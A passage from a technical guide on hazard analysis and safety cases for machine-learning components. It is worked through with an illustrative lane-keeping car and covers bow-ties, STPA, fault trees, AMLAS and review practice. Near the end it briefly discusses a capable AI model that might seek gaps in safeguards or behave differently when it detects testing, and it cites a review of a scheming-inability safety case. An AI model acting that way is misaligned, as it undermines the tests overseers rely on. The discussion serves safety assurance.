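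Jia divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, as many sepsis studies do, but a newer study casts doubt on this practice. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested it on insulin dosing with 30 simulated diabetic patients. Every agent trained on four-hour steps did worse than the policy that had generated its data. Evaluation on data regrouped the same way did not reveal this, because it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved.

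One reason is that grouping records into time steps can make cause and effect look reversed. In real intensive-care records, when a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same step, the reading could look like a result of the change. This happened to more than 70% of such pairs. This evidence concerns insulin rather than vasopressors, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may exaggerate the harm. But Jia's reward estimates also came from data grouped into four-hour steps, so they need checking on records with the original timing.

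Jia's first bow-tie already had a threat called "inappropriate training data", but the matching requirement covered only which patients to include. A threat with a broad name can look controlled when the team has dealt with only one of its causes.

Researchers at York, including Jia, have since moved on to arguments about whole systems. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general form for these arguments, and *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a diagnostic tool.

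### Several bow-ties, one safety architecture

Jia's two diagrams share an event, and a large project may have dozens of diagrams with shared events. If engineers draw each diagram separately, they can change a barrier in one and forget to change it in another. Denney, Pai and Whiteside (*Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*) encountered this problem while preparing a safety case for NASA drone flights beyond the pilots' sight.

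They store all the events and barriers in one graph, which together with the list of hazards they call a safety architecture. One chain in it runs as follows:

*another aircraft enters the drones' airspace → the aircraft and a drone get too close → they collide*

If an engineer selects the intrusion, the bow-tie shows it in the middle and the loss of separation on the right. Selecting the loss of separation moves that event to the middle and makes the intrusion a threat. The software draws both diagrams from the same graph, so the barriers between the two events, such as an independent way to abort the flight, are the same in each. Whether an event is a threat, a top event or a consequence therefore depends on which event the engineer selects.

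Their program, AdvoCATE, which Jia also used, can list every threat that relies on a given barrier. It warns about chains that have no barrier and about controls that occur twice on one path. The second warning would apply to the lane-keeping bow-tie above. The radar check hands control to the driver, and the barrier on the right also depends on the driver steering back, so one distracted driver defeats both. The US aviation regulator approved the drone flights on the basis of the safety case, which is good evidence that the method works on a real project, though not that it finds every cause.

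Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, apply the idea to a system much like lane keeping. A neural network estimates an aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller keeps the aircraft near the runway's centreline while it taxis. The top event is the aircraft straying too far from the centreline, and one threat is obscured runway markings. The prevention barriers include a runtime monitor and a switch to another source of position, and the recovery barrier is emergency braking.

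Denney and Pai attach measurements to these barriers, such as the number of times the system fails to disengage the network when it should. These measurements can reveal a barrier that operators have gradually relaxed because nothing has gone wrong yet. Their thresholds need to be set carefully. In Denney and Pai's example, the target is at most one runway overrun per million taxi operations, and a tenth of operations take place at dusk on a wet runway. They allow one overrun per 100,000 of those operations, which leaves no allowance for overruns in the other nine-tenths.

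### Choosing a diagram

The table also includes the control-structure diagram, which shows who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback those controllers receive. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on this diagram.

| Diagram | When to choose it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fishbone | At the start, to collect causes from people with different expertise | Combinations, order of events, probabilities, barriers and consequences |
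| Bow-tie | When the causes are known and the team needs to see what stops each one and what weakens the barriers | Combinations of threats, and feedback between them |
| Fault tree | When causes act in combination or the team needs a probability | Consequences, feedback, and conditions that vary by degree |
| Control-structure diagram | When parts that all work as specified could still interact dangerously | Probabilities, and errors in data or training unless the team includes development in the diagram |

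## Using STPA for causes that are not component failures

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts treat safety as a control problem. They ask who or what gives commands, what information those commands are based on, and how a command could be dangerous even when every component works. Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed the underlying theory of accidents, STAMP, in the early 2000s. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real projects.

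According to slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, a spacecraft was lost after its software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the shutdown to the legs, which vibrated as they unfolded and produced a touchdown signal. The computer disabled the thrusters because the signal indicated that the craft had landed. An engineer looking for a broken part could have missed this sequence.

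### The four steps

1. Name the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. For lane keeping, the loss is death or injury and the hazard is unintended lane departure. Turning the hazard around gives a constraint, that the car must not leave its lane unintentionally.
2. Draw the control structure. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It sends control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback in return. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which is its way of choosing what to do.
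3. Go through the control actions and work out how each could lead to a hazard.
4. Find loss scenarios, the circumstances that would explain each unsafe action, and write requirements that rule them out.

A simplified control structure for the car looks like this:

```
                    Driver
  switches on,      |    ^    dashboard picture,
  turns the wheel   v    |    feel of the wheel
           Lane-keeping controller
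  steering          |    ^    distance estimates
  command           v    |    from the ML component
                  Moving car
```

The ML component is part of the feedback from the car to the controller. The controller gets the car's position only from the ML component's estimates, and the component issues no commands itself. The driver can also see the road.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the steering command they might be:

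| Way of being unsafe | Lane-keeping example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No steering while the car drifts towards the line and the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| The controller gives it in the wrong circumstances | Steering left when the tyre is already close to the left boundary in force |
| The timing or order is wrong | Steering back only after the tyre has crossed the line |
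| It lasts too long or not long enough | Still steering left after the car has returned to the centre |

In step 3, the analysts list unsafe control actions without yet asking why the controller would behave that way or whether a safeguard would stop it. This keeps the analysts from removing an entry because they cannot immediately think of a cause.

### One steering command at roadworks

In the second row, the new left line at the roadworks is 1.0 metre to the right of an old one that is still visible (all lane-keeping numbers here are illustrative). The car's left tyre is 0.2 metres from the new line, but the ML component outputs 1.2 metres, the distance to the old line. The controller's target distance is 0.9 metres, so it steers left, across the new line.

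The analysts then work their way around the diagram.

The model's training images included few old markings, so it measures to the wrong line, and the controller's process model is off by a metre.

One cause is the driver's understanding of the function. After months on ordinary motorways, the driver expects it to stay in whatever lane a person would choose. The driver sees the cones, assumes the car is responding to them too, and waits.

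The dashboard gives the driver feedback by drawing a car between two white lines whenever the component reports two boundaries. The picture is the same whichever line the function is following.

*Feedback from the driver.* Eventually the driver nudges the wheel to the right with a torque of 2 newton metres. The designers wanted the function to hold its course in side winds, so the controller treats any torque below 3 newton metres as a disturbance and steers harder to the left. The driver feels the wheel resist and may well conclude that there is a good reason to steer left.

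Better training images would address only the first of these causes. For the others, the engineers could require the dashboard to mark the line being followed on the camera picture, and require the controller to give way when the driver opposes it for more than half a second. Both requirements are worth having even if the model improves, because they also help when the model mistakes a wet tar seam for paint.

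Other methods can leave the driver out of the analysis. In the hands-off driving case in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, the ISO 26262 assessment of unintended activation produced no safety requirements, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. Yet the assessment rated the possible injuries at the second-highest severity level, and the danger was that the driver would let go of the wheel. In an STPA, the driver's responsibility is an arrow in the diagram, and the analysts have to ask what feedback would prompt the driver to act on it.

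### The organisation that builds the model

The people who build the model also give instructions and depend on what comes back, so analysts can draw them in the same way:

```
                Safety team
  requirements      |    ^    test results
                    v    |
              Model developers
  data request      |    ^    images and labels
                    v    |
            Data collection team
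```

The data request is a control action. The team wrote it before the roadworks requirement existed, which STPA treats as a timing problem. In one possible loss scenario, the safety team told the developers about the new requirement, but the developers checked only that they had the 50,000 images they had asked for. The camera crews knew they had driven around roadworks to save time, but they delivered only images and labels and did not report what they had skipped. This suggests that the organisation should reopen the data request whenever it adds an ML safety requirement, and should require crews to report the conditions they did not film.

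Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, carried out this sort of analysis on three systems:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis
- a reinforcement-learning system, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without a person approving each dose
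- text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards for videos

They drew three boundaries for each system, around activities such as collecting data, developing the model and using it, and made a control diagram for each. They did not draw a boundary around the model alone, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them.

Many of the problems found with STPA were in the development process. In the sepsis project, the people processing the data could choose the wrong clinical variables. In the image project, developers could set a safety filter's threshold at a level that let harmful pictures through, receive incomplete safety requirements, or have no time to act on them before launch. One diagram had no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst who supplied the dataset's safety requirements, which suggested that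 somebody needed to approve the data. The cases repeatedly lacked a link between model developers and the people who had collected their data, often at a different time and for another purpose.

The diagrams also showed that a model's role can change without any change to the model. The sepsis alert is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result in either case. Retraining, updates and new uses can also leave safeguards out of date, and Rismani and colleagues consider this kind of loss scenario distinctive of AI.

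Some of what they call hazards would count as causes in the terms used here. For example, their guidelines include "The training dataset is not anonymised", which describes an error in development. An analyst adding such entries to an existing list would need to reclassify them.

The three analyses also drew on unequal amounts of information. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The analysis of the image models used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, while the sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published paper and one preliminary meeting. The lead author carried out all three, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The analyses are good evidence that STPA can be used on ML projects, but a second team might have produced a different list of hazards. Rismani and colleagues accept this, and recommend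 that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their results.

Rismani and colleagues found their loss scenarios by brainstorming around each diagram, so the results depended on the analyst. Thomas's later *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) partly addresses this by proposing a formal structure for scenarios, much like the fixed wording for unsafe control actions, so that reviewers can check for gaps. Other work examines how people might lose control of AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STAMP and STPA to describe loss of control in a more structured way and to help those responsible for an AI system's safe operation identify what could lead to it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) extends the analysis to companies that use AI agents for their own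 programming and research, and includes the developers who prompt the agents and the policies they work under.

### What a fault tree would find

INCOSE divides dangerous scenarios into those that involve an unreliable component and those that do not. It assigns fault trees, HAZOP and STPA to the first group, but only STPA to the second.

This division seems too strict. The fault tree for lane keeping already contains "model follows old marking", which involves no broken part, and an analyst could add "driver misunderstands the function". The methods differ in which causes they prompt the analyst to consider. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can help anticipate. Each has an obvious place in a control diagram, whereas an AND gate would not prompt an analyst to ask how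 the controller interprets a nudge on the wheel.

In fact, the lane-keeping tree assumed that the driver always takes over in time when the monitor detects an error. The STPA gives reasons to doubt that. Suppose the driver fails to do so in one case in five. The model follows an old marking 0.0002 times an hour and the monitor detects 95% of these errors, so the additional departures are:

0.0002 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.000038 per hour

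The total rises from 0.000011 to 0.000049 per hour, more than four times the original figure. STPA could not have produced that number because it doesn't use probabilities. But the fault tree's result was badly wrong until somebody questioned the assumption, so it makes sense to do the STPA first.

INCOSE's comparison is conceptual, whereas Rismani and colleagues applied both STPA and FMEA to the same text-to-image models. They judged STPA to be more structured and better at revealing hazards that come from how a company organises its development. This is modest support for STPA over FMEA, since they ran both analyses themselves and describe the result in general terms. They did not use a fault tree, so their study doesn't show how much a competent fault-tree analyst would miss.

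### From STPA to claims about general-purpose models

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes applying STPA to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk.

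Mylius's pattern turns each element of an STPA into part of the safety case. The examples below apply it to lane keeping:

| STPA element | What it becomes | Lane-keeping example |
|---|---|---|
| System and context | The top claim, that the system is safe to deploy there | Lane keeping is safe on marked motorways |
| Loss | A claim that the loss will not occur | Lane keeping causes no deaths or injuries |
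| Hazard | A claim that the hazard will not occur | The car does not leave its lane unintentionally |
| Control action | The means of preventing the hazard | Steering commands keep the car inside the boundary in force |
| Unsafe control action | A way that this means could fail, which the case must rule out | The controller steers left when the tyre is already close to the left boundary |
| Loss scenario | An explanation of that failure, which the case must also rule out | The controller treats the driver's nudge as wind |
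| Mitigation or requirement | Evidence | Tests in which the controller gives way within half a second |

The main benefit is traceability. If the manufacturer changes the torque threshold from 3 to 4 newton metres, an engineer can trace the change from the control structure to the loss scenario about the nudge, and then to every claim that depends on that scenario. Engineers can do the same when an accident disproves an assumption. In a safety case written as continuous text, somebody would have to remember where the threshold mattered.

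Mylius also suggests that the pattern helps build confidence that the case has missed no causal factor, but this is true only as far as the control diagram is complete. If the analysts forget that drivers nudge the wheel, the analysis will include no unsafe action, scenario or claim about it, and the argument will still look finished. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that the control structure matches the real system, supported by evidence such as observations of drivers.

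The claims are also absolute, whereas a safety case is normally an argument that a risk is acceptably low. For lane keeping, engineers could take a rate from the fault tree, but general-purpose models rarely have usable rates. In response to the criticism of subjectivity, Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method where data are sparse and the harm could be severe.

Mylius cites a trial of STPA at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a software service. According to Google, fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that a small STPA can be worth the effort, though a software service is easier to describe than a general-purpose model.

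### Long's objection

Other researchers doubt that anyone can describe such a model well enough to begin. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examined safety cases for the most capable AI systems in light of established assurance practice. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, questions whether that practice can be carried over at all. He argues that anyone who applies safety engineering to a highly capable system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the field that studies what an agent is and what it means for one to have beliefs and goals.

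The first difficulty is choosing the system boundary, which Long pictures as a border drawn across a large causal diagram. If the boundary is too narrow, the safety case will omit risks that the designer is responsible for. If it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things that nobody on the project can control. The choice is easy for the lane-keeping car, because the model can only output two distances. It is harder if a company's model writes and runs software that can reach other people's computers. A boundary around the company's own machines leaves out much of what the model can affect, while one around everything its programs might reach could include a large part of the internet.

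Naming causes is just as hard. Analysts using STPA explain an unsafe action by the controller's process model and control algorithm. In the car, engineers can read both, as a distance in memory and a steering rule in the code. With a highly capable model, they may not know which internal states represent beliefs about the world, or whether the model has stable goals that would explain its actions. If it does, it may look for gaps in the safeguards, whereas the car meets a road condition only by chance.

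STPA requires analysts to establish what people can do to the system and what they can find out about it, but it does not require a theory of how the agent works internally. The title of a paper by Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) on STAMP and language-model agents, *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, summarizes the idea well. Rismani and colleagues faced a milder form of the boundary problem with text-to-image models, which have no fixed use. They drew the boundary around making and publishing one output, such as a storyboard, where people still decided what to ask for and what to release. A developer could likewise draw the boundary around one use of a more capable model and claim safety only for that use.

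Rismani and colleagues point out that a control diagram can also reveal that a system is inherently unsafe, because it shows where people lack control. If the analysts can find no action that would stop a hazard in time, no safety case for that use can succeed, whatever the model's beliefs.

This answers the claim that safety engineers cannot get started, but it does not fully answer Long. Whoever controls a model relies on feedback about it, much of it from tests. Engineers can check the lane-keeping model by parking the car between painted lines, since the model's estimate doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking. A highly capable model might behave differently when it detects a test. Deciding how far to trust the test results would then require some understanding of what the model is trying to do, and Long says nobody can yet answer that kind of question. An STPA of such a system can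 give good grounds for refusing deployment, but much weaker grounds for allowing it.

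## Using the cause analysis in the safety argument

A fault tree or an STPA shows how the car could leave its lane, and the safety case has to give reasons to believe that this will seldom happen. Engineers therefore turn each cause in the analysis into a claim that they have dealt with it, then look for evidence that the claim is true.

### From cause to claim to evidence

Engineers can claim one of three things about a cause:

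- They have removed it. The training scripts and the car's software now use the same cropping code, for instance, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison of their images finds no difference.
- It is rare enough. The retrained model seldom follows an old marking, and tests at unfamiliar roadworks show how seldom.
- A barrier blocks it. When the model follows an old marking, a radar check detects the cones and the driver takes over, as trials on a test track confirm.

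Removal is the best of these, but engineers can rarely claim it for something a model has learned, because they cannot confirm from the model's weights that it no longer confuses two lines. They usually have to argue both that the error is rare and that a barrier blocks it.

Alongside the claims about individual causes, the argument still needs one that the list of causes is adequate.

### The argument about old lane markings

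Here is the part of the argument that deals with "model follows old lane markings", from the hazard down to the evidence (all numbers are illustrative):

1. Unintended lane departures to which the ML component contributes are acceptably rare on marked motorways. One claim for each cause supports this, together with the claim that the list of causes is adequate.
2. For this cause, the claim is that the car leaves its lane because of an old marking at most 0.00005 times an hour, or once in 20,000 hours.
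3. Three lower claims support that figure:
   - The car meets old markings at most 0.02 times an hour. The evidence is road authorities' records of roadworks.
   - The model follows the old marking in at most 1% of encounters. The evidence is tests at roadworks that the developers did not use in training.
   - The barrier fails in at most 24% of these cases. Tests show that the radar check misses the cones 5% of the time, and that the driver takes over too late in 20% of the remaining cases (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24).

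Multiplying the three gives 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.000048 per hour, which is just within the limit.

The evidence may still be too weak for the claim. The team reserved 50 roadworks sites for testing in its FMEA. If the model passes at all 50, the team can say with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than about 6% of encounters. With 6% in place of 1%, the result is 0.00029 per hour, nearly six times the limit. The team needs about 300 sites without a failure to support the 1% figure. If it improved the barrier instead, the barrier would have to fail in no more than 4% of cases, and the driver alone fails more often than that.

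The 5% for the barrier should describe how often the radar misses cones at places where the model goes wrong. If the model passes every test, the team has no such places to test the radar. It could use sites where the earlier version of the model failed, but it would then have to argue that the new model's remaining errors occur at similar sites.

### Gleirscher and Carlan's pattern

An argument pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, propose one that follows the steps of a hazard analysis. They had noticed that safety arguments are often too abstract. For example, engineers may cite a whole fault tree as a single piece of evidence, so a reader cannot tell what they did about any particular cause.

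The argument pattern has three modules. The main module lists the hazardous events and single failures that the engineers have to address. The second uses the causes from the analysis, which are minimal cut sets in a fault tree, failure modes in an FMEA, or unsafe control actions in STPA. The third covers the countermeasure for each cause, with the claim that the engineers derived a requirement from the analysis, changed the design to meet it and verified the change.

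Gleirscher and Carlan apply this to train doors. One hazardous event is that the train departs with its doors open, and one cut set is a faulty optical encoder together with faulty infrared sensors. The countermeasure is more robust sensors. For the old markings, the corresponding claims would be that the engineers used the fault tree to identify the combination of marking, model and monitor, then required a radar check and built it into the car, and that the check worked on a test track.

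Eighteen master's students, working in groups of three, tried an early version of the pattern. Four of the six groups could build an argument directly from their own analyses. This suggests the pattern is fairly easy to use, but it doesn't show that the resulting arguments were sound.

For fault trees, the pattern covers only cut sets with comparatively high probabilities, which is risky when the probabilities are doubtful. The estimated probability of the old-markings cut set rose tenfold once the analysts realised that the monitor had been trained on the same images as the model. If the first estimate had been low enough, the argument would have left this cause out. Gleirscher and Carlan omit common causes from their discussion for simplicity. They also leave to future work how to argue that the hazard analysis is trustworthy, so the claim that the list of causes is adequate needs support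 from another source.

### AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring ML components, organises the argument by development stage instead of by cause. The university published it as guidance in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues published a revised version in a 2025 journal article. That seems to be the latest edition, as the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* web page lists no later one. The page still offers a software tool from May 2022, which presumably follows the older guidance.

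The method has six stages. The last column of the table adds lane-keeping causes that a team would deal with at each one.

| Stage | What the team produces | Main claim | Lane-keeping cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in its defined environment | None; the hazards enter here |
| 2. Requirements | ML safety requirements on performance and robustness, and results of validating them | They preserve the intent of the component's requirements, and the model meets them | No requirement sets which line to follow |
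| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate datasets and a log of how the team made them | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Few images show old markings |
| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | The model and the way the team trained it are suitable | The training objective favours a point halfway between two lines |
| 5. Verification | Results on data kept from the developers | The model meets each ML safety requirement | The test set has few old markings |
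| 6. Deployment | A log of deployment assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, and integration tests | The component still meets its requirements in the car | Rounding to 8 bits shifts the estimate |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation. The completed patterns link together to form the component's safety case. For instance, the stage 1 pattern splits into an argument about development, which continues in stage 2, and an argument about deployment, which stage 6 supplies.

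Hazards enter only at stage 1, through the system safety requirements, and the pattern assumes that the system safety process identified the right ones. According to the original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the safety case for the whole system should justify this assumption. If nobody has linked roadworks to lane departure, a team could complete all six patterns correctly and still release a dangerous car. Paterson and colleagues report a real case of an incomplete hazard analysis. After a hospital began using a diagnostic tool for prostate cancer, a new hazardous condition emerged, in which the tool detects the cancer but marks too little of the tissue. This led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

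The argument patterns have no separate place for causes, so a team has to divide them among the claims about requirements, data, training and deployment, and keep its own record of which claim covers each cause.

The choice of verification data also affects what the team can claim about a cause. AMLAS calls for data that over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Testing on such data is a good way to find out whether the model ever follows an old marking, but the failure rate in the test is not an estimate of the rate on the road. To support the 1% in the argument above, the team also needs a sample of ordinary roadworks.

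The 2021 guidance required an "erroneous behaviour log" of the wrong outputs the team expected, and its deployment pattern claimed that the system would detect these errors and respond acceptably. The 2025 journal version replaces that log with a log of assumptions about matters such as hardware, sensors and operating conditions. This matters for causes because a model that follows an old marking may not violate any of these assumptions, since the camera is the right type and roadworks are part of the operational design domain. In their text, Paterson and colleagues still call for monitoring and recovery mechanisms, but the pattern no longer contains the two claims about expected errors.

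*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error and keeps the original log. A lane-keeping team would benefit from keeping it too, because they can record "measures to the old line" in it, next to the radar check.

Several teams have used AMLAS in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the ML component of a pedestrian braking system, although the system runs only in a simulator and has a deliberately minimal operational design domain. Paterson and colleagues treat such studies as some evidence that people can apply the method. Their open questions include how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds.

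### Patterns for hazard contribution modes

Smith and colleagues start from the component's output. They describe one argument pattern for each of their four hazard contribution modes, but show only the pattern for *expected and accurate* outputs. This mode includes precisely measuring the distance to a removed lane marking. The pattern's top claim is that the engineers have acceptably managed this mode for a particular hazard.

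Two arguments support the claim. The first is that each of the component's outputs is harmless when accurate, or that the system masks it once it crosses the safety threshold. The second is to argue that the engineers have mitigated each general cause of the mode. Suitable evidence would be training and validation data that include the conditions known to lead to the hazard, a training objective that penalises those conditions, and tests that cover them.

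The masking claim assumes that the system can detect when an output has crossed the threshold. That is doubtful for removed markings, because the estimates look normal. The lane-keeping team would need to support the assumption with its own evidence, such as the tests of the radar check.

The team also needs to replace the general causes with specific ones. "Known hazardous conditions are missing from the training data" could cover removed markings, wet roads and glare, so the team might mitigate only one of these and mark the whole claim as satisfied.

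For the unexpected modes, Smith and colleagues ask for further evidence, including a comprehensive definition of the operating environment and evidence of protection during operation. An overarching pattern then combines the four modes into a claim about everything the component contributes to the hazard. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this is only part of the assurance, because a component's contribution often depends on how it interacts with others. For example, the controller that treats the driver's nudge as wind makes a wrong estimate more dangerous without changing the estimate.

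### What "all credible causes" leaves out

The consultancy Adelard included the claim that the list of causes is adequate in a set of argument templates it wrote for Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory. The hazard analysis template by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) has six claims. Three concern the risk criteria, process and people used in the analysis. The other three are that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls.

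Bloomfield and colleagues explain that "credible" allows a team to ignore very unusual events that are possible in theory but unlikely in real life, as long as it justifies doing so. Some such limit is necessary, since no team can analyse every object that might fall on a camera. But the word can cover three quite different omissions:

- The team considered a cause and found it too rare to matter.
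- The team considered a cause but could not estimate how often it occurs. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of ML failures is hard to quantify, and suggest assuming the worst case if necessary.
- Nobody thought of the cause, so the team has made no judgement about whether it is credible.

Only the first omission fits the explanation that Bloomfield and colleagues give, and even then, whether an event is "rare" depends on whether the team considers one driver or the whole fleet. An event that occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving may never happen to a particular driver, but it will happen ten times a day in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day. Small omissions also add up. If the team leaves out 20 causes that could each produce 0.000005 departures an hour, together they could produce 0.0001 an hour, twice the limit for old markings. All these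 figures are illustrative.

A better claim would state how the team searched for causes, list the causes it rejected with the reason for each, and give an upper limit on their combined contribution. A reviewer could then challenge individual decisions. The list cannot include causes that nobody thought of, so the team needs other evidence about those.

The template suggests minutes of review meetings, simulation results, incident reports and cause-consequence analyses as evidence. Minutes only show which causes people discussed. Simulations and incident reports are more useful because they can reveal causes that nobody at the meeting considered. If a year of incident reports from similar cars reveals no new causes, that is modest support for the list being complete.

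### Gaps in a traceability table

A traceability table links each cause to its claim and evidence. This example covers three lane-keeping causes, each with a different gap. The figures are illustrative.

| Cause | Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller treats the driver's nudge as wind | None | None | The argument has no claim about this cause |
| Few training images show old markings | The model follows old markings in at most 1% of encounters | A record that the team collected images at 200 roadworks | The record describes the team's work, not the model's behaviour |
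| The car's software crops images too far left | Cropping shifts the estimate by less than 0.01 metres | A 2,000-kilometre test drive without a lane departure | The team cites the same drive for camera alignment, rounding and timing |

The safety argument has no claim about the nudge because the team found this cause with STPA but built the argument from the fault tree, which does not include it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest checking that somebody has considered controls for every identified cause. Software can do much of this checking by looking for empty cells.

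The other two rows have no empty cells, so someone has to check whether their evidence would look different if the cause were still present. The record of 200 roadworks would be the same if the retrained model still followed every old line, so it does not show that retraining removed the cause.

Published patterns can encourage this mistake. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of AMLAS, lists the properties that the data and the model should have, and argues that particular activities ensure each property. In its example, measures taken during training support a claim that the model is robust. But the paper also requires verification evidence to show that the model meets its safety requirements, and a team that uses only the part about activities will miss this.

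The stop-sign example by Paterson and colleagues shows that a record of activities can do little to support a claim. One data requirement is that each box drawn around a stop sign must contain the whole sign. Part of the evidence is that the labellers received training, but the training described covers labelling partly hidden vehicles. The other part is a random check of the finished labels, which is much better evidence because it could have revealed badly drawn boxes.

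The proper use of activity records is to show that a test result is trustworthy. A record that the developers never saw the 300 test sites makes the results from those sites more convincing, but it cannot replace the results.

The test drive is weak evidence for a different reason. It shows that the car stayed in its lane on one set of roads, but not that any particular cause is absent. For example, a misaligned camera could have cancelled out the cropping error. The team can keep the drive as evidence about the whole car, but each cause needs its own check, such as the pixel comparison for cropping.

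## Reviewing the analysis

People outside the team that wrote the cause analysis need to look for gaps in it, because the team has already overlooked whatever is missing. A traceability table can have a claim and a test for every listed cause and still omit a cause or misdescribe how one leads to a lane departure.

### Who should review, and in what order

A review team for the lane-keeping car could include a safety engineer from another project, an ML engineer who did not train the model, someone who knows the camera and controller, and a road engineer who plans roadworks. The people who wrote the analysis should answer the reviewers' questions but take no part in judging whether the answers are good enough.

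*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six people reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its AI models. The team had experience of safety assurance, AI governance and machine learning, and each member spent about a day a week on the review for three months. To avoid groupthink, they first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developers' natural bias towards their own conclusion. Barrett and colleagues also advise reviewers to work out for themselves how harm could arise, then compare the result with the developers' account.

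A lane-keeping review could follow a similar order:

1. Check that the basic documents exist, such as a system boundary, a list of hazards and test results for each requirement. If they do not, return the analysis.
2. Ask each reviewer to list possible causes alone, from a description of the car, before seeing the analysis.
3. Ask each reviewer to read the analysis alone and record any doubts.
4. Compare the lists and doubts in a meeting, and go through the diagrams together.
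5. Have the authors answer every doubt in writing, and let the reviewers decide which ones to close.

The first step can save a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues noticed many of the problems on their first reading. With closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before continuing.

### Five questions for a flawed diagram

This lane-departure diagram contains deliberate mistakes, and all its numbers are illustrative:

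```
 Bright work lamps       Few training images
         |                of old markings
         v                       v
      Distance estimate 1 metre too large
                     |
   Barrier 1: smoothing over five frames
   Barrier 2: second model checks the estimate
   Barrier 3: radar check hands over to driver
   Barrier 4: driver notices and steers back
                     |
                     v
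          Unintended lane departure
```

According to a note beside it, barriers 2, 3 and 4 are independent and each fails in 5% of cases. If so, only one bad estimate in 8,000 would lead to a departure (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125).

*Is each link causal?* The analysis lists the lamps as a cause because most of the bad estimates came from lit roadworks, but those sites also have old markings. A reviewer can ask for recordings of the same site with the lamps off. If the estimate is still a metre too large, the lamps did not cause the error. The arrow from the shortage of images skips a step, because the shortage has no effect until the car meets old markings.

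*Are causes missing at any stage?* The shortage of images is a cause from the learning stage, and the lamps are a cause from operation. The diagram has no causes from specification or implementation, so the reviewer should ask which requirement defines the line the car should follow, and whether anyone has compared the cropping code in the car with the cropping code used for training.

*Is a barrier counted twice?* As in the bow-tie for lane keeping, barriers 3 and 4 both need the driver to steer.

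*Are the independence claims justified?* The second model uses the same camera and training images as the first, so the two have a common cause of error.

*Does each mitigation address the cause or only its symptom?* Smoothing does neither here, because the estimate is wrong by the same amount in every frame and averaging five frames leaves the error unchanged. The other barriers act on the symptom, which is useful because a radar check can also help when the error has a different cause. But nothing in the diagram makes the model less likely to follow an old line, so the analysis should include more training images from roadworks as a mitigation.

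The corrections can raise the note's result by a factor of nearly 1,000. Suppose tests show that the second model misses half of the first model's errors. If a driver who gets no alert never reacts, barriers 3 and 4 together fail in 24% of cases, the figure from the safety argument about old markings. Even if the radar's misses are unrelated to the second model's, about one bad estimate in eight then leads to a departure (0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12).

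### Hazard relation diagrams

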